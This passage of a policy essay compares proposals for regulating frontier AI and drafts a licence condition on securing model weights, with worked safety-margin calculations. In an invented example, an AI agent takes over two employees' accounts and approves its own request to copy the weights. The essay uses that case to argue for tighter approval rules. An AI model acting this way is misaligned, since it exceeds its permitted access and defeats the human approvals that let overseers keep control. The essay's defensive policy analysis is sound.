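*Guardrails for growth* combines rules and goals. The committee lists ten gaps in British law. Four mainly need fixed law: Britain lacks powers to access models and halt deployment, compulsory incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers. Others depend more on judgement, such as the missing definition of acceptable harm, weak containment of models before release and the absence of safety evidence at release. The committee also says a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary. No developer can prevent every misuse of its model, so the duty would need a limit, such as "so far as is reasonably practicable". The committee thinks government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

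*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American paper that names no author or issuing organisation, would have government set more of the detail. Within six months, federal agencies would publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners inside the companies would check that each model's safeguards matched its risk.

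A common scale would spare developers from inventing their own, and everyone would know what each level required. The paper bases its scale on American nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. But an AI model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights when someone connects it to new tools. The paper proposes testing the levels against real incidents but sets no timetable for revising them, so they could go out of date just as a fixed capability test could.

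ARI's blueprint is closer to a nuclear licence. Each developer would write its own framework, and government would set minimum standards for it. Examiners would check both compliance (whether the developer follows its framework) and adequacy (whether the framework meets the minimums). Private firms could eventually take over much of the compliance checking, but never the adequacy checking. The regulator could add risk categories to the original five but not remove any of them. In a separate letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits.

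Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, emphasise constraints on development and deployment that outsiders can verify and audit. This is a sensible priority for a new regulator, but the practices that are easiest to audit may not reduce risk the most.

Others want little new regulation of either kind, at least for now. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the Commons committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing to any. *Radical Optionality* recommends steps, including reporting duties and whistleblower protection, that would strengthen governments without creating significant barriers to innovation. Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 on similar grounds, as a way to collect evidence before legislators commit to stricter policies that may not work. Some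 of the study's contributors have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI.

Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and companies only if it replaces a costly patchwork of state laws. This is an argument for uniformity, which precise rules provide better than goals. A national deadline of 72 hours would mean the same thing everywhere, whereas each state could interpret "adequate" differently.

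Advocates of light regulation therefore agree with their opponents on several of the least burdensome rules, such as reporting and whistleblower protection, which appear in nearly all of these plans. They mainly disagree about who decides what is safe enough, and a more precise statute cannot settle that until someone knows what it should require.

### A licence condition for weight security

Security of weights suits a mixture particularly well. Schuett and colleagues put it in the middle of their spectrum because good security depends on details that differ between companies, while national security experts already know a great deal about spies and thieves. A licence condition could read:

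1. The developer shall make and implement adequate arrangements to protect the weights of its frontier models from theft, including theft by its own AI systems.
2. For each model that it has not released, the developer shall ensure that:
   - nobody can copy the weights without approval from two people, neither of whom requested the copy; and
   - the data leaving the machines that hold the weights never exceeds 1% of the weights' size in one day.
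3. The regulator shall review both minimums within 12 months. Each minimum shall lapse after 18 months unless the regulator renews it and publishes its reasons.

Paragraph 1 sets the goal, which covers every route to theft. An inspector can check the minimums in paragraph 2 from approval records and network meters. The second minimum is a percentage because models differ in size, and a limit in gigabytes would need frequent changes. Under this limit, a thief who uses the network needs at least 100 days to take a full copy.

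Suppose the regulator chose 1% because drills showed that developers took up to 30 days to notice an unusual flow of data. The safety margin was:

100 days to steal ÷ 30 days to detect = 3.3

In this invented example, the regulator has three new pieces of evidence after a year. In one developer's test, an AI agent took over two employees' accounts and approved its own request for a copy of the weights. Researchers found that a thief could compress weights to a quarter of their size with little loss of quality, which cuts the time for a theft to 25 days. Better monitoring now detects unusual data flows within five days.

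The regulator would tighten the approval rule, so that both people must approve in person with a device no AI system can operate. An inspector could already have demanded this under paragraph 1 on the day of the test, without waiting for the review. But the limit on data can become looser. The margin is now 25 ÷ 5 = 5, higher than before. If the regulator raised the limit to 1.5% a day, a thief would need about 17 days:

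25 days ÷ 1.5 = 16.7 days, and 16.7 ÷ 5 = 3.3

The developer gets a faster network, and the margin returns to its original level.

A regulator that remembered only the number, and not how it was calculated, would probably never make this change. Officials get little credit for relaxing a security rule and are blamed if a theft follows. OpenAI's own proposal mentions strengthening rules as capabilities evolve, but not relaxing them. The condition therefore needs some protection against minimums that only rise, as they tended to in British nuclear regulation. Publishing the calculation with each minimum helps, because a developer can then point out that the facts have changed. The expiry date means the regulator must justify keeping an old number as well as setting a new one. ARI proposes a similar limit for its whole regime, which would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

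ARI's approach to individual standards is less flexible. It would let technical requirements relax as safety science improves, but never let the safety margin fall below that of the previous cycle. The example above would pass that test if the regulator had recorded 3.3 as its margin. But the regulator chose that margin with little experience. If several years of drills showed that a margin of two was ample, ARI's plan would still not let the regulator go below 3.3.

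Under the same plan, a developer that demonstrates stronger measures can prompt the government to raise the requirement for everyone. This spreads good ideas, but it also gives developers a reason to hide them. The regulator should first have to show that the stronger measure would reduce risk enough at other companies to justify its cost. Otherwise, as with the standby pumps, one company's answer to a local problem could become the next company's minimum requirement.

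There is a good argument for ARI's one-way floor. Developers have weakened their own promises under competitive pressure, and they would lobby hard at every review. An understaffed regulator might let a useful minimum lapse by accident. A theft of weights is as irreversible as a release. Two changes to paragraph 3 would reduce these dangers. Before relaxing a minimum, the regulator would have to publish its evidence and let outside security experts challenge it. If a minimum lapsed, the developer would have to keep its existing control until it had shown the regulator that a weaker one was still adequate under paragraph 1.
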